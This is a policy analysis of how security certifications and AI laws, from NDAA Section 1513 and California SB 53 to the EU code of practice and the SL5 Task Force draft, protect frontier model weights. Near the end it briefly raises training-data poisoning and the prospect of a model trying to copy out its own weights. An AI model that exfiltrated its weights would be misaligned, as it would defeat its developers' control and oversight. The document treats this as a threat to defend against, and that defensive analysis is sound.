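The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including some software, before they go on sale. A review process designed for pacemakers is a poor fit for a heart-monitoring app, which its maker may want to improve every few weeks. In 2017 the FDA began a pilot called Software Precertification, or Pre-Cert, with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Samsung, Roche and the diabetes software charity Tidepool.

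Under the plan, the FDA itself would appraise the company against five principles: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a proactive culture. A company that did well would become precertified. Its lower-risk products could then go on sale without prior review, and its riskier ones would get a shorter review. In exchange, the company would collect data on how its products performed in use and share it with the FDA.

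The FDA never put this into practice. US law requires the agency to judge devices, and a company's good standing cannot replace that judgment. In 2018 Senator Elizabeth Warren and two colleagues questioned whether the FDA had the authority for the program. The agency tried to run the pilot through an existing procedure for new types of device, but that procedure creates a category that any manufacturer can use later. The FDA therefore could not reserve the shorter route for companies it had appraised. It also could not demand more information from participants than the law already required.

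In its final report in September 2022, the FDA concluded that the approach was not practical under its current powers and that a new way of regulating such software would need new legislation. The plan assumed that appraising a maker predicts the safety of its next product, but the pilot had too few products available to test that assumption.

Three months later, Congress gave the FDA a narrower power. A manufacturer can now submit a plan for specified future changes along with its device, and if the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. The card industry gives its qualified software makers a similar permission, but the FDA's applies to only one device, and the manufacturer has to describe the changes in advance.

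### Europe's plan to certify "cyber posture"

The European Union's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 set up a common framework for cybersecurity certificates. The framework covers information technology products, services and processes, and later also managed security services, in which an outside company handles part of a customer's security. It has produced little so far. According to *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), the European Commission's proposed replacement for the Act, the first scheme was a European version of Common Criteria, which arrived only in early 2024, almost five years after the Act. Schemes for cloud services and 5G stalled, partly because of disputes over data sovereignty.

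The January 2026 proposal would speed up the creation of schemes and make it possible to certify an entity's *cyber posture*, meaning the organization's own security, including how it manages its risks. The proposal distinguishes posture from how a vendor develops a product. It treats development-site audits, like those used in Common Criteria, as process certification.

The Commission proposed the addition mainly to reduce paperwork. Under the NIS2 Directive, companies in critical sectors such as energy, health and transport must manage their cybersecurity risks. NIS2 mostly sets a minimum, and member states can add to it, so a company that operates in several countries may have to prove its security several times in different ways. Privacy law and sector rules add more duties. With a posture certificate, the company could prove compliance once. The Commission estimates that its whole package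 would save businesses up to €15.3 billion over five years, and argues that less paperwork would free resources for actual security. This is plausible, but the Commission does not claim to have found that certified organizations suffer fewer break-ins.

On May 18, 2026, the Commission explained the idea to officials from the member states, in slides that the Council, which represents the governments, circulated as *EU cybersecurity certification of cyber posture* (2026). The main points were these:

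- A certificate covers an entity's organizational security for at least one of the proposal's security objectives, so two holders' certificates may cover different things.
- Self-assessment cannot earn the *presumption of conformity*, under which the authorities treat a holder as compliant with a law. All assessment must take place in the European Economic Area.
- The scheme can build on existing standards, including those of ISO/IEC and NIST.
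- *Extension profiles* cover the extra requirements of individual countries. A hosting company active in Belgium, Germany and Italy could show on one certificate that it meets the common rules and each country's additions.
- National authorities could no longer subject a holder to regular and targeted security audits under NIS2. They would still supervise the company and enforce the law, and the scheme would include continuing tests and inspections.
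- For now, only NIS2 would give the certificate this legal effect. The slides mention the EU's privacy law as another possible use but note that no legal power for it exists yet.

Under the proposal, posture schemes also need not have assurance levels. A certificate might then show that a company complies with NIS2 but not how thoroughly the assessor checked, which Common Criteria at least records. The slides leave open how much of a company a certificate must cover.

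Industry groups like the presumption of conformity but worry about duplication. Orgalim's *Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), a position paper from a European manufacturers' group, wants the scheme to align fully with existing frameworks such as ISO/IEC 27001 and to replace national certificates. It objects to any mandatory use and to new fees that manufacturers might have to pay. It also asks for a European scheme for industrial products, systems, processes and services based on IEC 62443. DIGITALEUROPE's *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026), from a technology trade association, warns that extension profiles could in effect become national rules. This concern is reasonable, because the profiles would attach different national requirements to one certificate without harmonizing them.

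All these groups represent companies that would pay for certificates, so one would expect them to want fewer and cheaper ones. BusinessEurope's *Cybersecurity Act II Position Paper* (2026) also asks for indicators of how ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, performs, including how many companies adopt each scheme and whether security improves in practice. None of the established schemes publishes figures on whether security improves.

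The Commission also considered requiring posture certificates for the most important entities but decided against it. According to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (May 22, 2026), governments generally welcomed the voluntary approach and the changes to certification, but asked for a bigger role in making the schemes and doubted some of the deadlines. The Commission's supporting analysis has met more criticism. Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps* reports that the Commission's own scrutiny board rejected the first draft and approved the second with reservations.

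Most of the political argument has been about another part of the bill, which would let the EU designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks and shut out suppliers linked to them. In September, a draft report from the responsible European Parliament committee proposed amendments, which pv magazine's *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026) interpreted as a move toward judging suppliers individually. In late November, governments dropped the country designation for fear of Chinese trade retaliation but kept the rest of the reform, according to Clubic's French news report *L'UE renonce à désigner la Chine comme menace cyber*.

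The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text. The European Commission intends to request a posture scheme only after the law takes effect, and ENISA would then normally have a year to draft it. Even if the law took effect early in 2027, the first certificates would be unlikely before 2028, and the history of earlier schemes suggests a longer wait.

The Commission's plan also addresses the question NESAS left open about Huawei. In mobile networks, certifiers would not be allowed to certify anything from a supplier the EU has classed as high-risk. A government decision about the supplier could thus rule out certification before any technical evaluation, however well the equipment might do in the laboratory.

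### What the combinations have in common

| Scheme | Organization | Product | What one certificate saves on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| NESAS | Vendor's development process | Release of network equipment | One audit serves many products |
| Payment cards | Software maker's process; merchant's environment | Terminals and software | Qualified makers assess some of their own changes; certified encryption shrinks the merchant's scope |
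| IEC 62443 | Maker's process; operating site | Components and systems | The certifier does not audit the maker again for each product |
| FDA pilot | Software maker | Medical software | The product would have had a shorter review or none; never took effect |
| EU proposal | Entity's cyber posture | Products, services and processes | Undecided; the posture scheme may supplement those for cloud and managed security services |

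In the three schemes that work, a certificate for the maker saves repeated audits or speeds up later changes, but it does not replace the first examination of a product. The FDA had hoped it could do so for lower-risk software. Experience with Common Criteria supports keeping the first examination, because the ROCA flaw reached millions of users even though evaluators had audited the sites where Infineon developed its high-assurance chips.

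One certificate can rely on another only if someone can check the connection between them. A NESAS laboratory asks for evidence that the audited process produced the particular release, and a shop that uses a P2PE service keeps a list of its terminals. This connection failed when the British center could not match Huawei's source code to the installed software.

Having one body write the rules for every layer also helps. The card industry's council does this, so its standard for encryption services can require an approved terminal, and its merchant rules can give credit for using that service. The FDA controlled product reviews but had no legal power to give a company's appraisal any effect.

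NESAS, the software lifecycle standard and the FDA pilot examine the company that makes a product, while PCI DSS and the new industrial site program examine the company that uses it. Makers are easier to persuade to get certified, because they can spread the cost over all their customers. Merchants comply with PCI DSS largely because the card companies can penalize them through their banks, and no one has similar power over most factories. An AI developer is a user of the chips and key stores it buys and a maker of the model it delivers to a cloud partner. Even a thorough audit of how Larkfield develops its models would not show how well it guards the finished file.

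## What do laws and proposals for AI developers certify?

The US Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write security rules for AI suppliers, in an order that explicitly covers model weights. Other laws mostly require developers to describe how they protect their weights. Researchers and industry groups have proposed stricter schemes, but none is in operation.

### Section 1513 and the systems the Pentagon buys

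Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual US defense policy law, became law on December 18, 2025. The text, archived in the AGORA collection of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the secretary of defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for AI, then amend the procurement rules so that contractors must follow it. The framework must address insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, tampering, and the exposure or theft of AI systems.

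The rules define a *covered technology* as an AI system that the department acquires, together with the components involved in developing and deploying it, including source code, model weights, training data, and details of the system's methods and algorithms. A *covered entity* is anyone with a contract or other agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host such a technology. The purchase of a product therefore triggers the rules, which apply to the organization that handles it.

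If Larkfield sold its model to the Pentagon, it would have to protect the weights wherever it keeps them, including on the two laptops. Its cloud partner would be a covered entity only if that company had its own agreement with the Pentagon. The outside evaluator has an agreement only with Larkfield, so the section would not apply to it directly. The Pentagon could close that gap by requiring contractors to pass the rules on to subcontractors, as an existing clause on defense information does in some cases.

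A harder problem is that a developer's most capable model is often one it has not released. Larkfield could sell the Pentagon an older model while its newest one stayed outside the framework. It is also unclear whether an agency that pays for access over the internet has "acquired" a system.

Where the definition applies, it is very broad. It lists weights alongside research methods, so tracing everything on the list would bring most of Larkfield's research staff into scope. Congress seems to have recognized this risk, because the requirements must be "narrowly tailored" to the technology each contractor handles and the task it performs. A company that only hosts a model might then face rules about weights but not about research notes.

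The framework must also be proportionate to the risk of theft or tampering and must prioritize the most capable systems. In the top tier, contractors must provide protection similar to that of *national security systems*, which US agencies use for purposes such as intelligence, military command and classified information. Congress wants the framework to extend existing ones such as CMMC where feasible. But CMMC protects unclassified information, so the top tier would probably have to go beyond even CMMC Level 3.

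Section 1513 does not name an assessor or set a penalty. The procurement rules would have to do both, and a contractor that lied about its compliance might then face a False Claims Act suit like the one against the ILC companies. The secretary must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development, which gives him considerable discretion to require less.

### A framework attached to a suspended scheme

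Congress set no deadline for the framework. It required only a status update from the Pentagon by June 16, 2026, according to *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Pentagon does not appear to have published either the update or a framework. According to the same note, CMMC itself began with a provision in the defense law for fiscal 2020 and became final only in autumn 2025. At that pace, AI suppliers would face binding rules in about 2031.

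The July suspension of CMMC's second phase left section 1513 in place but stopped the outside assessments that would have given an extended CMMC much of its value. According to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review Of Cybersecurity Certification* (2026), the department also suspended later milestones, so the government's Level 3 assessments will not phase in as planned either. Contractors must still protect defense information and report incidents. If the Pentagon added its AI framework to CMMC now, Larkfield would assess itself unless the department picked it for one of the few government-led assessments.

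The reasons for the suspension apply only partly to AI developers. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) describes complaints from small and mid-sized suppliers about compliance costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for an auditor. A company that spends a billion dollars a year on research can afford those costs, but the Pentagon also buys AI from small firms for which they would be a burden. Even a large developer might wait a long time for an auditor, since few assessors are likely to know how a training cluster works.

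At the November hearing, a contractor said the department's reform task force had concluded that clearer marking of CUI would do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs, MeriTalk reports. That may be a more useful lesson. Weights are easier to mark than CUI, because a company can recognize a terabyte file and its compressed versions far more reliably than it can decide which pages of an engineering package are sensitive. But the "details of any methods and algorithms" in section 1513 would be as hard to mark as CUI.

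Other parts of the same law overlap with section 1513. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists three of them:

- Section 1512 requires a security policy for the AI systems that the department itself uses.
- Section 1533 sets up a team to write a framework for assessing AI models, including their performance, testing and security.
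- Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states.

The section 1533 assessments would cover the model, while section 1513 covers the contractor. The guidance under section 6601 could help any developer, including those that don't sell to the Pentagon, but the summary doesn't mention any duty to follow it.

The administration has shown little interest in a broader mandate. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion article, notes that President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2 explicitly rejected the idea that security requires a licensing regime for AI development. The article treats the order and the CMMC suspension as one policy of moving faster with less bureaucracy while keeping security requirements real. However, it is hard to tell whether the requirements are real without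 an outside assessor.

### State laws and published promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

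The law does not say how strong that security must be. One company could describe two-party control and a cap on outgoing data, and another could describe little more than passwords. Both would comply if they did what they had described. A company must also explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its measures against them, but it does not have to hire anyone to test its security. It may leave details out of the published version to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity.

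California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. This gives security promises legal force, but a company that promises less takes on less legal risk.

SB 53 also requires developers to report *critical safety incidents* to the state, usually within 15 days. Theft of the weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a theft could therefore wait to report it until someone was hurt, although an early warning would be much more useful to the state for preventing harm.

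New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it after the governor signed it, and it now largely follows California's approach, in which a company's security duties come mainly from the framework it publishes. New York assigns oversight to a new office in its financial regulator, requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A standing office could at least develop the expertise to judge whether a framework is good.

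Another California bill, SB 813, deals more directly with outside checks. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025. Under its 2025 text, the attorney general approves private bodies that certify AI models and applications. A body applying for approval must explain how it would deal with several listed dangers, including the exfiltration of models. A developer whose model is certified gets a defense in lawsuits over injuries or property damage that the model causes.

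This scheme is close to a product certificate for the model. It rewards safe behavior in normal use better than it rewards protecting the weights, because a model can behave well in every test while copies of its weights sit on laptops. Certifying bodies could also require storage controls, but the 2025 text largely leaves those requirements to each body. Several bodies might compete for the same few developers, which would give each body a reason to require less.

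The 2025 text of the other bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, requires auditors to enroll with the state before they carry out AI audits that state law requires, and restricts their conflicts of interest. That would help customers and regulators judge the auditors. But SB 53 does not require an audit, so the register would do little for weight security until another law required one.

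### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with *systemic risk*, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act gives little detail on what is adequate, so independent experts wrote a more detailed code of practice, published in July 2025, which a provider can sign to show that it complies.

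A signatory first sets a *security goal* that names the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any others it should expect given what its models can do. This goal is roughly equivalent to RAND's SL3, but the signatory must aim higher if states are likely to target the model.

The code then goes into much more detail on weights than the state laws do. Among other measures, it calls for:

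- an internal registry of every device and location that stores the weights;
- alerts when someone copies them to a device the company does not manage;
- encryption in storage and transit, with the weights decrypted only for legitimate use and only into temporary memory;
- background checks on people who could read or change the weights.

A registry alone would not help Larkfield, because the company's own list leaves out the laptops. The alerts might have exposed the mistake when the two researchers made their copies, if the company managed the laptops' connections well enough to notice.

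A signatory may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective. The code also exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from them. Providers must protect the weights of all other models until they publish or securely delete them, so old checkpoints remain covered when a new model arrives.

No one issues a certificate under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code provides for outside evaluators who examine what a model can do, and for independent security reviews in some circumstances, but it has no approved list of security assessors and no pass mark. The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers and can ask them for information. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories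 must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of weights, within five days of learning of it, even if no one has been hurt.

The code's unit is the model, but its scope follows the weights to the company's buildings, devices and staff. Of the rules now in force, it comes closest to defining scope by data flow. Its weakness is that the provider does nearly all the checking itself.

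On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on self-policing that no court can enforce. Press reports describe commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. SB 53 does not require an external auditor. The accord's effect on weight security depends on whether the auditor examines the systems that hold the weights or mainly the company's governance.

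### RAND's three regimes

The laws above leave most of the checking to the developer. In the RAND comparison of US security rules, Mitch and colleagues outline three possible regimes for a fuller scheme, with different sponsors.

In the first, *government-enforced standards*, Congress would pass a law covering every developer of a general-purpose model above a certain amount of training compute. A new institute in the Department of Commerce would administer it. Developers would register their models, assess themselves and submit a security plan, and the institute would sort them into tiers by risk. Officials would then approve the plan, inspect the premises, and hire or employ testers to try to break in. A developer that failed would first have to correct the problem, and could later face penalties, public disclosure or an order to suspend operations.

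The second is *authorization for federal use*, an extension of FedRAMP. It would apply only to developers whose systems federal agencies use. An outside assessor would audit each developer against requirements that get stricter with the sensitivity of the government's data and the harm a failure could do, and the government could suspend or revoke the authorization. Its main purpose is to ensure that a model used for government decisions works as it should. Copying the weights without changing them would not affect how the model works, so this regime could end up with weaker rules against theft unless its drafters deliberately included strong ones.

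The third is *industry certification*. Developers would form a consortium, agree on a standard, and pay for outside audits. A committee would review the results and list certified companies in a public registry. A company that failed could lose its certificate, and the consortium would make this public.

Mitch and colleagues add a fourth option, in which companies regulate themselves and the government helps with standards, threat intelligence, staff vetting and penetration tests. They rate the options as follows.

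| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These are the researchers' judgments, drawn from case studies and interviews. They think a scheme that participants can leave cannot require very much of them. A developer that finds the federal requirements too strict can give up its federal customers, and some defense firms already avoid classified work for that reason. The industry consortium has even less leverage over its members because, unlike the card companies, it could only take away a certificate. But Mitch and colleagues argue that companies that write their own rules may follow them more sincerely,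 and that the rules may fit the work better.

The top rating for government enforcement assumes that Congress passes the law, sets strict requirements and pays for enough skilled inspectors. The institute that Mitch and colleagues have in mind does not exist yet, and Executive Order 14409 suggests that the current administration would not want to create one with the power to suspend a developer's work.

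Enforcement is another difficulty, because the three regimes studied seldom punish anyone and usually give an organization time to fix what an inspector has found. That is sensible for a missing security plan, but a corrective plan cannot bring back stolen weights. Inspections before a theft therefore matter more for protecting weights than penalties afterwards, which favors the first regime, the only one of the three with government penetration tests.

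The three also mix products and organizations as the unit of certification. All of them would reach the company through its models or its customers, and the first and third would start when a model is registered. But Mitch and colleagues describe the result of the third as a certified firm. They would need to settle whether a certificate that began with one registered model also covered the developer's 60 old checkpoints.

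### A common starting point for requirements

All three regimes need a list of requirements, which Mitch and colleagues leave mostly to later work. Several groups have started from NIST SP 800-53, the large catalogue of security controls that FedRAMP is based on. Many of its controls contain blanks. One, for example, requires two people to approve certain actions but lets the organization choose which ones. An *overlay* fills in such blanks and adds guidance for one kind of system.

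NIST asked for comments on a plan for AI overlays in August 2025 and has since renamed the project from "Securing AI Systems" to "Super Intelligence Systems". *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also recommends an overlay, added to the catalogue's strictest standard selection of controls. It recommends that developers document where the networks that connect AI chips, and the networks that manage them, need different protections. It also says that data center standards outside classified settings rarely require enough protection against *emanations*, the electromagnetic signals that equipment leaks and a spy can pick up.

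The most ambitious overlay comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers, AI company staff and security specialists that aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a draft standard among the group's main deliverables, and the group published version 0.1 in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues limited this version to measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, so that a developer could later switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A full standard would add many more controls, including most of those for the US military's cloud systems that hold secret data.

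### The enclave inside the closed network

The draft applies to *covered models*, which each developer designates by setting its own capability thresholds. A developer could therefore leave out a model that an outsider would have included. ISO/IEC 27001 gives companies the same freedom over scope.

A developer would build an *SL5 Network* for its covered models, with no connection to any outside network. The network could span several sites joined by encrypted links. It would contain one or more *weight enclaves* for the machines that need the weights, for example to train or run the model.

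Only software that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run inside an enclave. Researchers cannot type in code and run it there. Most experiments, including those the model writes and runs, take place on confined machines in the wider network. Each enclave stays within a single building, and no network directly connects enclaves.

The cap on outbound data sits at the edge of the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for it and leave developers to set one low enough that stealing the weights would take too long to be worth trying. They suggest ways to use the capacity well, such as discarding the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. If a model writes nine words of reasoning for each word of its answer, a cable that carries only the answers can serve ten times as many requests. The draft calls for other controls where the weights are not much larger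 than the outputs people need.

The closed network contains no machine that the public can reach, so Larkfield could not serve a covered model to customers over the internet from inside it. The cloud partner could not do so either, unless it stopped serving the public and met the same requirements. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they have in mind a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and earns more by using its model for that research than by serving customers. A developer that still depends on selling access would have to withhold its best model or run it under weaker protection.

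### What is a product, a site or an organization requirement

The draft clearly calls for certified products in only one case, the encryptors that connect two sites. The developer checks nearly everything else itself.

| Requirement | Kind | Who confirms it under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Network encryptors validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3, two in series from different suppliers | Product | An accredited laboratory and the US and Canadian governments |
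| AI chips that control access to their own memory, prove their identity and resist tampering | Product | The developer tests a sample before accepting delivery |
| Shielded racks for machines that process covered models | Product | No tester named |
| Windowless buildings with shielding, alarms and double-door entries | Site | The developer's chief security officer or site security manager |
| Cap on outbound data from each enclave | Site | The developer, which runs its own attempts to get data out |
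| Five grades of staff vetting and monitoring | Organization | The developer |
| Two people's approval for operations on weights | Organization | The developer, helped by technical controls |
| Continuous assessment of suppliers | Organization | The developer |

The draft's chip requirements go beyond what vendors sell. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for memory isolation. The draft requires the chip itself to refuse access, even to an intruder in full control of the server. It also requires tamper protection around the parts that do the calculations, because the weights have to be readable there. The draft does not propose a Common Criteria profile for such chips.

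For buildings, the draft borrows from ICD 705, the directive that governs the rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. Such a room has unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, and phones and other wireless devices are not allowed inside. The draft also requires each rack that holds model weights to have its own shield, which weakens escaping signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. In government, an official with no stake in the company accredits the room, but the draft gives that role to the company's own chief security officer, which makes the accreditation a declaration in ISO/IEC's terms.

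The staff rules use five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances. Staff at the top two levels are also interviewed, as are people who know them. The company screens people again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff from the third level up must report foreign contacts. Staff at the fifth level, who act as custodians of the weights, also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company.

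Only people at the fifth level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorized people must always be present. Staffing a room around the clock therefore takes 336 person-hours a week, or at least nine full-time custodians before allowing for holidays and illness. Every place from which staff can reach the SL5 Network must be such a room, including researchers' offices. Read literally, this requires each researcher on the network to have either the custodians' clearance or an escort. The group may not have intended that, since it reserves the fifth level for a small number of trusted roles. The next version could clarify this.

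### Questions the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure about some core parts of their design, starting with whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. A government can search intelligence files and criminal records that a company cannot see, so the group thinks developers may need classified contracts or new laws to get government help with vetting. Laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely a company can monitor its employees, and the group has not settled how to screen staff who are not US citizens.

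A second uncertainty concerns the text, code and images that a developer brings into the closed network. Someone could plant material in them that corrupts the model during training or manipulates it later. Under the draft, incoming data stays in a separate area until software has screened it, and people review whatever the software flags. The draft also acknowledges that the best available detection does not work well against skilled attackers.

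The third affects how developers build their largest models. If encrypted long-distance links cannot withstand attacks by a state, staff would have to carry large transfers between sites on physical media, and training one model across several data centers might become impossible. The group speculates that sites could get around this by exchanging updates once a day by courier.

In the draft, the group asks whether a private company's accreditation of its own building gives any real assurance compared with a government's. It also asks whether FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is enough for the encryptors, since the National Security Agency certifies stronger ones that only government bodies and their contractors can get. The group does not know whether chips with the required features will exist in time. Version 0.1 has no measures specifically against a model that tries to copy out its own weights, but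 the group treats this as a form of insider threat and expects many of the same defenses to help.

The table sets the draft beside the laws and the other proposals.

| Instrument | Unit | Reach over weights | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 | AI system the Pentagon acquires, in the hands of its contractor | Weights, code, data and methods of that system | Undecided; CMMC now relies mainly on self-assessment | Undecided; probably contract remedies |
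| California SB 53 | Company and its published framework | Unreleased weights, at a strength the company chooses | The company; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813, 2025 text | Model or application | Exfiltration is one of the risks a certifying body must address | State-approved private body | Loss of the certificate and the legal defense |
| New York RAISE Act | Company and its published framework | Largely as in California | A new state office oversees the company | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
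| EU code of practice | Model with systemic risk, plus its infrastructure | Every device and place that stores unreleased weights | The provider; the AI Office supervises | Fines under the AI Act, up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
| White House accord | Company | Depends on the auditor's scope | External auditor | Nothing a court can enforce |
| Government-enforced standards (Mitch and colleagues) | Developer of a model above a compute threshold | Theft and misuse, including by states | Government inspectors and testers | Penalties or suspension of operations |
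| Authorization for federal use (Mitch and colleagues) | Developer whose systems agencies use | Depends on the sensitivity of the government's use | Outside assessor | Loss of federal authorization |
| Industry certification (Mitch and colleagues) | Company | Whatever the consortium agrees | Outside auditor and a committee | Loss of the certificate, with publicity |
| SL5 draft (Thiergart and colleagues) | None; lists product, site and organization requirements | Every system with network access to the weights of models the developer designates | Mostly the developer; laboratories for encryptors | Nothing |
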